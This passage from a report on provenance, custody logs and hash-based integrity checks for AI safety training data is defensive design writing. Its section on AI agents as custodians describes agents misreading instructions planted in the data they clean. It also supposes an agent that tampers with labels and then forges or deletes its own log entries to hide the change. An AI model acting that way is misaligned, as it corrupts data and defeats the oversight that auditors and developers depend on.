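The last level is the important one here. MLCommons illustrates it with a table of labelled images that has an extra column for the annotator's ID. The Croissant file declares that this column identifies whom each label "was attributed to", so software can read the labeller of every row. The example dataset already has such a column, so its developer would only need to add a few lines to the description. The same column can hold the IDs of people and programs, which suits a dataset where both L-17 and M-01 assign labels. The developer could also add guideline version, time and batch as further annotations.

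The example in the specification also includes each annotator's gender and age. Those details help researchers study whether different groups label differently, but they are nearly useless for a tampering audit. An access log or a work schedule would be more useful for that purpose.

Croissant can also record the number of rows, which would reveal missing records in the same way as the batch counts. Replacing one row with another would go undetected by this check, because the count would not change.

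A training program can load a dataset correctly from its Croissant file while ignoring the provenance recorded there, because MLCommons leaves it to whoever uses the file to interpret terms from outside vocabularies such as PROV. Repositories may also generate the Croissant file from an existing data card, and any mistake copied into the card would then reappear in the file.

### Optional checksums and no signature

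Croissant relies on checksums for integrity. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if the file changes. A dataset's maker "may" give one for each file, and MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers, so that users can check whether the files they downloaded are the ones described.

The specification advises leaving out the checksum for files that are still growing. Its example is a collection of stock prices with one file per year. In 2023, the maker can give checksums for the 2000 to 2022 files but should wait until 2024 to add one for the 2023 file, because each daily update would make the old checksum wrong and could cause an error. If somebody changes a file from an earlier year, the maker should also issue a new version number.

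Omitting the checksum while a file is still changing is reasonable for stock prices, but for safety data it can leave a gap during labelling. Suppose the firm returns six batches a week and the developer adds each one to a single large file. The file should have no checksum until all 66 batches are in, which takes eleven weeks, so for about ten weeks nobody could use the Croissant description to detect a change to the first batch. A second version of the specification's stock example avoids this problem by putting each day's prices in a new file that nobody writes to again. A developer who stores each batch in its own file can likewise give it a checksum on the day it arrives.

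The samples in the specification suggest that dataset makers may get checksums wrong. SHA-256 values are usually written as 64 characters, but both "sha256" values for PASS have 32, and one in another sample has 40. If a real description contained these values, a program that computed the correct SHA-256 value would find a mismatch even if the file hadn't changed. After several such false alarms, an auditor might start to ignore mismatches.

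A more serious weakness is that the checksum is ordinary text in an editable description. It protects the data only from people who cannot edit the description, and an insider who can change the records may well be able to edit both. MLCommons does not require a digital signature on the description, which would narrow this gap by tying the contents to the holder of a secret key.

Provenance schemes in other fields have included signatures. *Applying COSE Signatures for YANG Data Provenance*, a draft from the internet standards body IETF, covers data about network devices. It uses signatures to let a recipient verify the data's origin and integrity even when the data did not come directly from its source over a protected connection. Training data that a developer receives through a contractor usually arrives indirectly in the same way. HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance*, a profile for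 health data, includes the signature as an optional field. It also lists ways a process may have used an earlier item, including "removal", which would be useful for recording what the filters take out of a safety dataset.

### The OASIS draft

A committee at OASIS, another standards organisation, is working on a provenance metadata standard for all kinds of business data, including data for AI. According to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft were among the companies that proposed the committee, together with the Data & Trust Alliance, which had written an earlier version of the standard.

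The committee started in January 2025. In spring 2026, six of its eight voting members voted in favour of a first draft (thread started by Bobbitt, 2026, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*). The draft is dated 7 May 2026 and was open for public comment until 12 June. Hagen, one of the draft's two editors, told a commenter that the committee would deal with the comments after that date (Hagen, 2026, *Receipt of dps-prov-meta-0-1-csdpr-01 feedback from Thomas Schmidt*). OASIS does not seem to have announced a later stage since, so it is best to treat the text as a draft that may change.

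OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) describes a standardised way to track the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data. That stated purpose covers what an auditor wants, but the schema from which the committee started covers integrity much less and has no heading for a hash or a signature. An outline in OASIS's *Naming for DP Model and Specification* (2025) lists its 18 headings in three groups. The "source" group contains only the issuer. The "provenance" group contains five headings, including the origin, the generation method and the period when the data was generated. The other twelve are in the "use" group and cover matters such as licences, patents, consents and where a company may store the data.

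The committee considered these contents provisional, and the 2026 draft may have added to them. One member suggested in the same discussion that the metadata include the date of the last change, a history, and links to further "verifiable claims". Such a link could lead to a signed record.

In *Help in resolving comment on source/provenance/use on PR#20*, Sparrell (2025) relayed a reviewer's question about why provenance and source were separate groups. A colleague answered that the three groups serve technical, legal and business users, who read the metadata for different reasons. The Data & Trust Alliance had settled on the groups after more than 55 conversations with practitioners, compliance staff and lawyers. A scheme built around those readers will naturally give a lot of space to what a company is allowed to do with data, but someone looking for an insider's changes has different needs.

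The tags are also limited in detail, because the committee intends them for databases, tables and columns. A tag on the example dataset's label column could include the labelling firm's name and the month, but an auditor couldn't learn from it that L-17 labelled record 18,204, because that fact applies to only one row.

### The schemes and the seven questions

The table below applies the seven questions from the InterPARES requirements to these schemes. PROV has no column because it supplies terms that other schemes use. The OASIS column is based on the 2025 outline and the list of baseline fields in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a talk by the committee's co-chair.

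| Question | Datasheets and data cards | Croissant 1.1 | OASIS, early field lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who made each record, when, and under which guideline and batch? | For the dataset as a whole, in prose | Yes, down to a single label, if the maker adds it | Issuer, dates and method, for the dataset or a column |
| 2. Who could change records, and is there a log? | No | No field for access rights or logs | Tracking access is a stated use, but the lists have no field for a log |
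| 3. Would anyone notice a loss or corruption, and could they undo it? | A datasheet shows whether the makers kept raw data | Optional checksums and row counts; no provision for restoring data | Integrity is an aim, without a hash field |
| 4. Does each record have the prescribed form? | Only a general description | Data types, keys and lists of allowed values | Data format |
| 5. Which copy counts, and who vouches for it? | The makers' own account | Recommended version number; no required signature | Unique identifier and issuer; no signature field |
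| 6. Did someone document each handover? | Sometimes, in prose | Can name the earlier source; no receipts | Source and lineage; no receipts |
| 7. What did each filter or copy change? | Cleaning steps, in prose | Can name each processing step | Lineage, meaning what has happened to the data over time |

These schemes let makers describe the origin of their data quite well, and Croissant in particular would hold every field of record 18,204. The schemes are weakest at recording who has routine access to the data, although these are the people an auditor most needs to know about. PROV can name the person who made a recorded change, but an insider who secretly changes a label will not record it, so an auditor also needs a list of access rights and an independent log.

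A dataset's documentation may describe its origin well but provide poor evidence of its integrity, which makes some of the four kinds of fault hard to detect. A checksum computed before an alteration would reveal it, unless someone also replaced the checksum. Row counts reveal the simple removal of rows. If someone inserted false rows before the maker computed the checksum, Croissant offers only the labeller's ID, which is itself false in those rows. None of the schemes helps when a labeller deliberately submits false labels.

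### Published safety datasets

Developers of safety datasets publish some of this information, usually as extra columns. With the label-source column in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, an auditor can separate human labels from model labels and draw a sample from each group. But the value "human" may cover many people. If one of them had mislabelled records on purpose, the auditor could not pick out that person's work from the column, and so could not use the smaller samples that an ID such as L-17 allows.

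The rule files in HaloGuard's release show an auditor what each category was supposed to contain, and the links between partner records would make a missing partner easy to notice. The developers' audit logs are relevant to the seventh question. The release does worse on the sixth, because the export drops the tags an auditor would need to tell whether a developer put odd spacing in a prompt deliberately or the text was corrupted later.

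Training software doesn't need these extras, but a developer who removes them to save space loses the link between a judgement and the person who made it. Shuffling the rows afterwards also destroys the order in which the batches arrived. Archivists keep each creator's records together, apart from those of others, and in the order the creator gave them, because a record's neighbours are part of the evidence for what it is. A developer can easily follow the same rule by archiving the batches as they arrived and shuffling only a working copy.

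### An archival objection

Many archivists would find this test narrow. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, provenance meant tying a body of records to a single creator, and archivists saw themselves as neutral guardians of evidence. Many now understand provenance more broadly, as the social circumstances in which people made, kept and selected records. One example in the archival literature is a journal that a fur trader wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Its provenance includes the trader, his employer, the Aboriginal communities from whom the practice of writing on birchbark came, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who turned it into a book in 1999.

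On this view, work on AI data provenance treats datasets too much like laboratory measurements and looks for a single source, usually to settle ownership. But record 18,204 has several creators. Somebody wrote the guideline, a model wrote the prompt, labeller L-17 judged it, and the firm decided how many prompts L-17 had to get through in an hour. A field for the labeller's ID leaves out this context. It also can't show whether guideline 3.2 was ambiguous about messages from banks, or whose idea of harm the guideline expressed.

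A related objection is that a completed documentation form can guide the work of describing records but cannot replace the person doing it. Archivists treat description as a form of interpretation. They look for evidence about who made a group of records and why, and they draw inferences where the evidence has gaps. An organisation that adopts a documentation standard without paying anyone to do this work will get forms like the copied data cards of 2022.

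This is largely right about datasets in general, and especially about reliability. An auditor deciding how far to trust L-17's labels can learn more from the pay, the pace and the wording of the guideline than from any checksum. Tampering is a narrower question of whether somebody has changed the label L-17 assigned to record 18,204. The answer doesn't depend on how many creators the record has or whether the guideline was fair, so people who disagree about both can check it in the same way. A strict evidential test is useful for that check.

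Trained people are still needed after the test has found a discrepancy. Suppose the developer's file and the firm's copy differ in 410 rows, and the correction log accounts for 371 of them. A program can produce both numbers, but someone has to investigate the remaining 39 by reading them, asking the firm whether it reissued a batch, and checking whether an engineer was fixing labels before the log began. Jo and Gebru wanted organisations to employ full-time data staff for reasons of ethics and inclusion, and the same staff could do this work.

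## Chain of custody from the labeller to the training run

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who held the data or could change it, and of each handover. The documentation schemes described so far have no field for handover receipts, so a developer who wants a chain of custody has to build it. Archivists and criminal investigators have long experience with custody. Archivists mostly used it as a reason to trust records they had not examined, while investigators use it to defend a particular piece of evidence in court.

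### Jenkinson's claim and how it weakened

Hilary Jenkinson, who worked at the Public Record Office in London from 1906 to 1954, tied a record's authenticity to continuous custody by its creator and the creator's legitimate successors. According to *Jenkinson’s Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes* (Eastwood, 2004), he reasoned that the creator has an interest in keeping its records free from tampering. *Authenticity and Appraisal* (2002) traces this interest to the creator's need to rely on the records in its own work.

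Jenkinson's example of a break in custody was an account book from an early seventeenth-century court. One entry helped scholars date a Shakespeare play, and it would have been excellent evidence if the book had stayed where it belonged. But a Shakespeare enthusiast had held the book for a time, and some people suspected him of writing the entry himself. The gap in custody damaged the evidence whether or not he had forged the entry.

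Even when custody was unbroken, archivists would say only that a record was as authentic as on the day it reached the archive. Training data calls for the same caution. If the developer's custody log begins when batch 37 arrives, it can show at most that the batch is as authentic as it was when the labelling firm sent it.

Jenkinson's argument about motive fits some custodians of the example dataset better than others. The developer will train a classifier on the labels, so it has good reason to keep them intact. The labelling firm needs them mainly until the client has paid, and L-17 never uses them. Jenkinson also trusted records because people make them to get business done, with no later reader in mind. But labellers make training labels for later use in training a classifier, so anyone who wants to influence the classifier knows which records matter.

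According to *Authenticity and Appraisal*, archivists can no longer presume that electronic records are authentic from the creator's reliance on them and unbroken custody alone. A computer stores a record's components and reassembles them each time someone opens it, and every reassembly or move to a new system can introduce a change. *Authenticity and Appraisal* therefore proposes an "unbroken chain of preservation", which begins with how people create the records and includes documentation of every later change.

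In *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics*, Duranti treats unbroken custody as an assurance of a record's integrity "until proof to the contrary", provided that metadata attest to it. The metadata should name everyone who handled the record and whoever was responsible for keeping it. They should also list annotations, technical changes, the time of transfer to a trusted custodian, and any duplicates outside the system.

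The presumption of authenticity therefore builds gradually but can be lost at once. An access log showing that only L-17's account wrote the label on record 18,204 would strengthen it, and a receipt for batch 37 would strengthen it a little more. But if the firm's copy then had a different label and nobody could explain why, the presumption would fail for that record, however good the receipts were.

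InterPARES describes a back-up procedure in which the creator should be able to rebuild its current records from any back-up copy and the audit trail since that copy. An auditor could turn this into a test. For the example dataset, the auditor would take the 66 batch files as the firm delivered them, apply every logged change in order, and compare the result with the file the developer trained on. Any difference would be an unlogged change. In the earlier example, where 410 rows differed and the log accounted for 371, this would reveal the other 39. It would also reveal a row that a reviewer properly corrected to "harmful" and somebody later changed back, which a simple count of log entries would miss.

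### Custody rules in court

In criminal cases, the chain of custody begins when an investigator collects an item and ends when someone returns or destroys it. NIST's *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), which deals with physical evidence, warns that a lapse in handling or documentation can leave a court unable to rely on an item.

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. This is close to the archival definition of authenticity, but the bar is low, because the judge only decides whether a jury could reasonably accept the item as genuine.

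Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since December 2017, let a party authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Joseph explains in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that 902(13) covers evidence generated by an electronic system, such as a security system's entry and exit records, and 902(14) covers digital copies of data from a device, such as a phone or a hard drive. Under the text of 902(13), reprinted in *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, a qualified person must certify that the system "produces an accurate result". A 902(14) certificate concerns a process of digital identification, usually comparing the hashes of the original and the copy.

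If the example dataset were used as evidence in court, the firm's login records would fall under 902(13) and a copy of batch 37 under 902(14). Neither certificate would show that L-17's judgement was sound. An "accurate result" from a labelling tool means only that the tool correctly recorded which button L-17 pressed. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for computer networks that preserve evidence of intrusions, notes that the two provisions address only authentication, and that hashes and signatures alone do not make evidence admissible.

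Court cases also have an opposing side, which a data audit lacks. According to a legal analysis that Duranti quotes, lawyers who challenge computer evidence have often accepted that the jury may see it, then used the chain of custody to attack its reliability. Nobody has a comparable reason to attack a training set's custody log, so gaps in it can remain for years unless the developer assigns someone to look for them.

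ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), is the international guidance for investigators. It has a clause on the chain of custody and an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. Its requirements for handling evidence include auditability, repeatability and justifiability. It does not prescribe particular tools or cover the analysis or admissibility of evidence.

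The most useful passage in ISO/IEC 27037 for training data may be the one on the standard's limits. It describes the procedures as reactive, meaning that investigators use them after an incident, and contrasts them with "forensic readiness", in which an organisation plans ahead so that usable evidence will exist. A developer needs forensic readiness because, by the time anyone suspects batch 37, the firm may have deleted the login records for May.

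Custody of training data differs from custody of criminal evidence in two ways. Investigators try to keep an item unchanged, whereas developers expect to correct and reformat a dataset, so its custody log has to document changes as well as handovers. A broken chain of custody is also less serious for a developer. A prosecutor cannot collect last year's fingerprints again, but a developer can have batch 37 relabelled, which at a minute per record takes a little over eight hours. The new labels would be new records with their own dates and labellers, and would not show what had happened to the doubtful ones they replaced.

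### Following record 18,204

Forensic practice is a good starting point for deciding what a custody entry should contain. *The Chain of Custody in the Era of Modern Forensics* describes a sample container label with a unique number, the place, date and time of collection, and the names and signatures of the collector and any witnesses. CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), a European specification for evidence from chemical, biological, nuclear and similar incidents, has digital fields for the current holder and for the time and place of each transfer.

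When a batch file is handed over, the entry should identify the file and give its row count and hash, the sender, the receiver, the time, and the file's location before and after. The sender and receiver should each write their own entry so that an auditor can check one against the other.

InterPARES also expects an archive to verify that the sender had authority to transfer the records, and to compare them with the description in the terms of the transfer. As the receiver, the developer of the example dataset can make this comparison unusually well because it wrote the order. It sent out 500 prompts for batch 37, so the same 500 should come back unchanged except for the added labels and the details of the labelling.

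The table follows the record through eight stages. It assumes that the developer later mixes the 33,000 records with 12,000 older ones for training.

| Stage | Who could change the record | What the custody entry must contain | What a gap would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt source | Staff who write the guideline | Guideline version, full text, author, date of approval | The record cites version 3.2, but nobody kept its text |
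| Generating model | The engineer who runs it; anyone who can edit its instructions | Model version, instructions, settings, time, number of prompts | The model produced more prompts than went to the firm, and the list of removed duplicates does not cover the difference |
| Labeller | L-17; an administrator of the labelling tool | Labeller ID, guideline version, time, batch, login session | L-17 had no session open at 10:42 |
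| Vendor export | The firm's staff and scripts | Batch, row count, hash, time, sender | The firm exported the file on Thursday and uploaded it on Friday, with no entry for the night |
| Developer's intake | Intake staff; anyone who can write to the folder | Receipt that matches the sender's entry, location, name of the checker | The folder holds 66 batches, with receipts for 65 |
| Cleaning | Engineers, scripts, AI agents | Script version, settings, rows in and out, list of changed rows | The row count is right, but some labels differ and no list explains them |
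| Mixing | Whoever assembles the training file | Every source file, its row count and version, the rule for combining them | The file has 45,000 rows, but the listed sources add up to 44,950 |
| Training job | Anyone who can edit the job's settings or its input file | Exact input file, column mapping, job number, account, start time | Somebody changed the input file after its final approval |

The first stage is easy to overlook because the guideline is not part of the dataset. InterPARES advises that when an organisation changes the recipients on an e-mail distribution list, it should archive the old list with the messages sent to it and the new list with the later ones. Similarly, the text of guideline 3.2 has to stay with record 18,204 even if the developer now uses version 4. Without that text, an auditor who finds "harmless" beside the bank prompt cannot tell whether L-17 followed the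 guideline or broke it.

The labelling stage is the weakest in the chain. When a later stage goes wrong, someone upstream still has an earlier copy, because sending a file does not remove it from the sender's computer. But no label exists until L-17 presses the button, and only the firm has it until the export. If a batch takes three days to fill, an administrator at the firm could change a label for up to three days without creating a difference between the firm's copy and the developer's.

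A separate register can shorten that window. InterPARES observes that entries in an independent register of all records corroborate a record's own metadata. The labelling tool could send the developer a list of record numbers and labels every hour, long before the batch is complete. If an administrator changed a label the next day, it would no longer match the list. The developer would have to keep those lists where the firm cannot reach them.

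Cleaning and mixing can make records hard to trace. After shuffling, record 18,204 may be row 31,077 of the training file, so an auditor can follow it only if the row includes its record number as a field. When duplicate removal reduces two records to one, the entry should show which was kept, since L-17 and M-01 may have labelled the two copies differently.

### Recording a legitimate correction

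Digital archives document changes of this kind with PREMIS, a data dictionary that the Library of Congress maintains. It partly overlaps with PROV, but its terms come from the daily work of maintaining stored files. It distinguishes four kinds of entity. *Objects* are the things an archive keeps, *events* are actions that affect them, *agents* are the people, organisations or programs involved, and *rights* are permissions to do something with an object.

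Suppose L-17 marked record 18,204 "harmless" by mistake, and a reviewer noticed a week later. The event entry for the correction could look like this:

| PREMIS field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | EV-0212 |
| Event type | modification |
| Date and time | 21 May 2026, 15:10 UTC |
| Event detail | Second review replaces "harmless" with "harmful" under guideline 3.2; review ticket 88 |
| Event outcome | Version 2 saved, version 1 kept |
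| Linking agents | R-04 (authorizer), E-02 (implementer), relabelling script 1.4 (executing program) |
| Linking objects | Record 18,204 version 1 (source), record 18,204 version 2 (outcome) |

A rights statement could also record that reviewers may modify labels until 30 June, when the developer freezes the dataset. Archives mostly use these statements for copyright and licences, but PREMIS includes "modify" among its suggested acts for them.

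Only the first three fields are compulsory. A log could therefore be valid PREMIS and still show an auditor only that something happened to some record at 15:10, so the developer has to require the other fields.

A tamperer can fill in the same fields, so a complete entry doesn't prove that the change was legitimate either. But an auditor can check the entry against other records. Version 1 should match the firm's copy. Ticket 88 should exist in the review system, with a date before the change, and R-04's work queue should contain the record. The change should fall within the period when reviewers had permission. To pass off tampering as a correction, an insider would need to make false entries in several systems, some of which other people run.

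The auditor should check R-04's queue before asking R-04, because a reviewer who handled hundreds of tickets in May might confirm a false one in good faith. Wu's participants mostly failed to notice when they were defending a choice they had never made.

Missing entries are harder to interpret. If versions 1 and 2 differ and no recorded event explains the change, an engineer may have fixed an obvious mistake without writing it down. The sensible response is to treat the change as unexplained, restore version 1 and send the record through review again. This takes a minute or two, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether anyone acted dishonestly.

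### Scale AI and Mercor

Two incidents at large data suppliers show how weak custody can be in practice, and how easily a report that data was exposed can lead people to believe it was changed.

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, was managing client projects in public Google Docs (summarised in Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages of project material for Google, Meta and xAI. Anyone with the link could read the documents and edit some of them. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google, labelled audio clips for Meta and a set of 700 prompts for xAI. Other files listed contractors by name with ratings such as "high quality" or "cheating". Scale said it had disabled public sharing and was investigating.

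This establishes that outsiders could have changed some files, but Ticong reports no case in which one did. Evidence of such a change would have to come from another source, such as a document's version history or an older copy on a client's computer. A version history might show that a file was changed but not who changed it, because Google Docs does not name editors who are not signed in. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between detecting an alteration and attributing it to someone, and both matter for a public document.

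The exposed manuals may be more worrying than the exposed data. If somebody had changed a sentence in a manual, honest labellers would have followed the altered instruction and produced wrong labels under their own names. Every later custody entry for those labels would be correct, so an auditor could find the cause only by comparing the manual the labellers used with the version the client approved.

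The second incident was a theft from Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data and whose customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects software to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), two tainted versions were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys, including those for cloud storage and databases.

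Mercor confirmed that it was among thousands of affected companies. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) distinguishes this confirmation from the claim by a second group, Lapsus$, that it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Reports that the stolen material included customers' datasets were unconfirmed when the story broke. According to The Next Web, the breach may also have exposed labelling protocols. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated and continued its projects.

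Neither article reports that anyone altered training data, and groups that steal data for extortion usually want to sell it or be paid for not publishing it. But stolen database keys may let whoever holds them change data as well as read it, so a customer would want to check whether its data had been altered. How much it could check would depend on when each delivery arrived.

Suppose a similar breach hit the labelling firm just after it delivered batch 40. The developer already has copies of the first 20,000 records and can compare them with the firm's. For the remaining 13,000, an intruder could have changed labels before the export, and the two copies would still match. The hourly register would help if the intruder couldn't also control what the labelling tool sent. Otherwise, the developer would have to relabel a sample or all of the later batches.

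Even the first 20,000 are safe only if the firm's upload account can add files to the developer's folder but cannot replace existing ones. If it can do both, an intruder who stole the firm's keys could overwrite batches the developer had already accepted.

Stolen keys also make attribution less reliable. *CUSTOS* warns that when an intruder misuses a valid session, investigators may have to reconstruct events from incomplete or scattered records. The firm's log would list the intruder's changes under the account owner's name, so an auditor who trusted the log would blame the wrong person.

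### AI agents as custodians

Developers increasingly use AI agents to clean and assemble data. An agent that can write to the dataset is in practice a custodian, because it can change the records. Custody rules written for people are based on the assumption that a name in the log refers to the same person over time and that this person can be questioned later. An agent's name guarantees neither, because the provider may replace the model behind it overnight and dozens of copies may run under one account.

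| What to log | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| A separate account for each running agent, and the agent or person that started it | To tell the agent's changes from those of the engineer whose access it uses |
| The person responsible for the run | To know who authorised it and can answer for it |
| The exact model version and settings | To find every other run that used the same model, if that model turns out to be faulty |
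| The full instructions, including any later messages | To see whether anyone asked for the change |
| The agent's permissions | To know which files it could have changed |
| Every command, with the affected rows before and after | To reverse the changes or replay them |

If an engineer tells an agent to "fix obvious labelling errors", almost any change falls within the task, and the auditor cannot tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones. It is safer for the agent to propose corrections and for another account to apply the ones a reviewer accepts. Each accepted correction then has an event entry like the one for record 18,204.

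Agents that clean safety data read text that people or models wrote to make AI systems misbehave, and an agent might mistake a sentence in that text for an instruction. The log should therefore record which rows the agent had read before each change, so that an investigator can check whether something in the data caused it.

All this information is nearly useless as evidence if the agent can edit the log. Suppose an agent with write access to the event file changes 32 labels from "harmful" to "harmless". If it adds 32 well-formed correction events, the replay test will succeed because the log and the data will match. If it instead deletes the entries for its own commands, the replay will reveal 32 unexplained changes, but the log will no longer show who made them. The agent's own summary of its work is no better as evidence, because the agent is the party under examination, but an auditor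 can use it to decide where to look.

The program that executes the agent's commands, rather than the agent, should write the log and store it where the agent's account has no write access. This log covers only actions taken through that program. If the agent can also reach the dataset with an engineer's saved password, the log will be accurate but incomplete. Comparing it with the storage system's record of when each file changed would reveal some of these cases.

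### Dishonest labellers and custodians

A chain of custody cannot reveal that labeller L-17 knowingly entered a false label, because it documents only what happens after the label is recorded. But once a reviewer discovers the lie by other means, the reviewer can use the chain to find everything else L-17 labelled.

A dishonest custodian is a more direct threat to the method. Jenkinson assumed that custodians want their records intact, and a log controlled by one custodian is reliable only if that is true. The usual safeguards are to divide the work among several people and to have someone other than the custodian hold the log.

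Dividing duties prevents anyone from completing a change alone. The reviewer who approves a correction cannot apply it, the engineer who applies it cannot edit the log, and a third person checks the changes against the log. An insider who altered the data alone would therefore leave an unapproved change or a missing log entry. Two people working together could still produce a consistent false record, as could one administrator who controls all the accounts. In a small team, one person may fill all three roles when the team is busy.

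The division is also weaker when AI agents fill the roles. If one copy of a model proposes corrections and another approves them, both are likely to miss the same errors. Both may also be misaligned, and Bowers and colleagues list misalignment among the possible threats. Using a different developer's model for approval would help somewhat, and a human reviewer would help more, though people get careless when nearly every proposal they see is correct.

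If the developer sends each day's log entries to another organisation, an insider who later rewrites them, for example by editing the May log in August, will create a mismatch with the outside copy. Duranti requires the organisation holding that copy to be neutral, with no reason to alter the records or let others do so, and to know how to protect them. The labelling firm doesn't qualify to hold the log of its own work, because it has a reason to hide mistakes that could lose it the contract.

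Some designs go further and spread the log across several organisations in a shared ledger, so that no single custodian can alter it unnoticed. Whoever holds the log, it contains only what the developer chose to send. If an insider changes a label and writes a false entry before the transfer, the log will preserve that entry like any other. A change made through an unlogged route will not appear in any copy.

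## Detecting changed files with hashes, signatures and dated logs

A custody log can show that the labelling firm sent batch 37 in May and that the developer received it. To find out whether the developer still has the same file in October, an auditor needs a fixity check, which computes the file's current hash and compares it with one computed earlier. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any size. Its designers intended it to make finding two different files with the same hash infeasible.

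### How archives check fixity

An archive computes and stores a hash when a file arrives, then recomputes it on a schedule to help date any change. If the check succeeds on 1 June and fails on 1 July, the file changed in June, so the auditor has one month of access logs to read and can restore the file from a back-up made before June.

Many libraries and archives, including the Library of Congress, package their files in a format called BagIt. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) defines a "bag" as a folder that holds the files together with a manifest, a text file that lists each of them with its hash. For the example dataset, the developer could put the 66 batch files and the text of guideline 3.2 in one bag, with 67 lines in the manifest. The bag is *complete* if it contains every listed file and no unlisted ones. It is *valid* if it is complete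 and every hash matches. A missing or extra batch would make the bag incomplete, while a changed label would leave it complete but invalid.

Kunze and colleagues designed the manifest to catch accidental corruption, and they warn that it does not withstand an active attack. An insider may be able to edit the manifest along with the data, as with Croissant's checksums. Kunze and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures to guard against this. A simpler precaution is to e-mail the manifest to an outside party on the day the developer makes the bag.

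Some archives also compare independent copies with one another. In LOCKSS, a system for preserving electronic journals, each library keeps its own copy on cheap hardware, and the libraries find and repair damage together, as *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* describes. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* gives the procedure:

1. About every three months, a library's computer invites a random sample of the other libraries that hold the same material to vote.
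2. It sends them a random value. Each voter hashes that value together with its own copy and returns the result.
3. If the computer loses by a landslide, for example by disagreeing with 80% of the votes, it treats its own copy as damaged and repairs it from one of the others.

The random value prevents a library that has lost the content from answering with an old stored hash. According to *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, an attacker would have to alter the vast majority of the copies within a short period to get a change past the vote. The paper also argues that a system using both votes and stored hashes would be more resistant than one using either alone.

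Developers won't send thousands of harmful prompts to dozens of libraries, but the developer, the labelling firm and an outside archive could each realistically keep a copy. If one of the three copies differs from the other two, the auditor can start with that one, whereas a mismatch between only two copies wouldn't show which had changed. The copies have to be independent. If the archive's copy synchronises automatically with the developer's, an insider's change will spread to both, and the labelling firm's correct copy will look like the altered one.

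### When someone takes the first hash

A hash can reveal only the changes that come after it. If an insider alters 32 labels on Monday and the developer computes the first hash on Tuesday, every later check will confirm the altered file. For record 18,204, the timing matters as follows:

| First hash | Who could have changed the label unnoticed before it |
|---|---|
| In the labelling tool, when L-17 presses the button | Nobody, if the tool works properly |
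| At the firm's export, up to three days later | The firm's administrators and scripts |
| At the developer's intake | The same, and anyone with access to the file on its way |
| Just before training | All of these, and the developer's engineers, scripts and AI agents |

The developer could get close to the first row of this table by extending the hourly register of labels described earlier. If the labelling tool sent a hash of each full record with its label, the register would also protect the prompt, the guideline version and the labeller's ID.

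### A hash tree over the example dataset

One hash for the whole file shows that something changed, but not what. A hash tree can locate the change. To build one, a program hashes every record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left.

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function with two-digit results. The hash of a record is its record number plus the sum of the letters in its label (a = 1, b = 2, up to z = 26), keeping only the last two digits. The letters in "harmful" add up to 79 and those in "harmless" to 95. The hash of a pair is 3 times the left value plus 7 times the right value, again keeping only the last two digits.

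| | Original labels | Record 18,204 changed to "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Record 18,203, harmless | 98 | 98 |
| Record 18,204, harmful | 83 | **99** |
| Record 18,205, harmful | 84 | 84 |
| Record 18,206, harmless | 01 | 01 |
| First pair | 3 × 98 + 7 × 83 = 875, so 75 | 3 × 98 + 7 × 99 = 987, so **87** |
| Second pair | 3 × 84 + 7 × 1 = 259, so 59 | 59 |
| Root | 3 × 75 + 7 × 59 = 638, so 38 | 3 × 87 + 7 × 59 = 674, so **74** |

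The new label changes only the values on the path from record 18,204 to the root. To check that the original record belongs to the dataset with root 38, an auditor needs to know only the record, two other values (98 and 59), and whether each value goes on the left or the right. The auditor computes 83 from the record, combines it with 98 to get 75, and combines that with 59 to get 38.

The toy function has only 100 possible results, so about one altered file in 100 would leave the root at 38 by chance. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results.

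The full dataset needs 16 levels of pairing, because 2^15 is 32,768, slightly less than its 33,000 records. The developer can therefore use 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, to show that record 18,204 belongs to the set. N records need log2 N hashes, rounded up. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) pointed this out for dated documents in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. HaloGuard's 1,259,451 records would need 21 hashes, only five more than the 33,000 records need.

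If the firm and the developer each build a tree over their own copy and the roots differ because of one row, they can find that row by comparing 16 further pairs of hashes, without sending each other any prompts. An outside auditor can check a single record in the same way without receiving the other 32,999, which is useful when those records contain material the developer doesn't want to circulate.

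A hash can still reveal a little about a record. A label has only two possible values, so someone who knows the rest of the record could hash both versions and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing and disclosing the number only with the record.

### Who vouches for a hash, and since when

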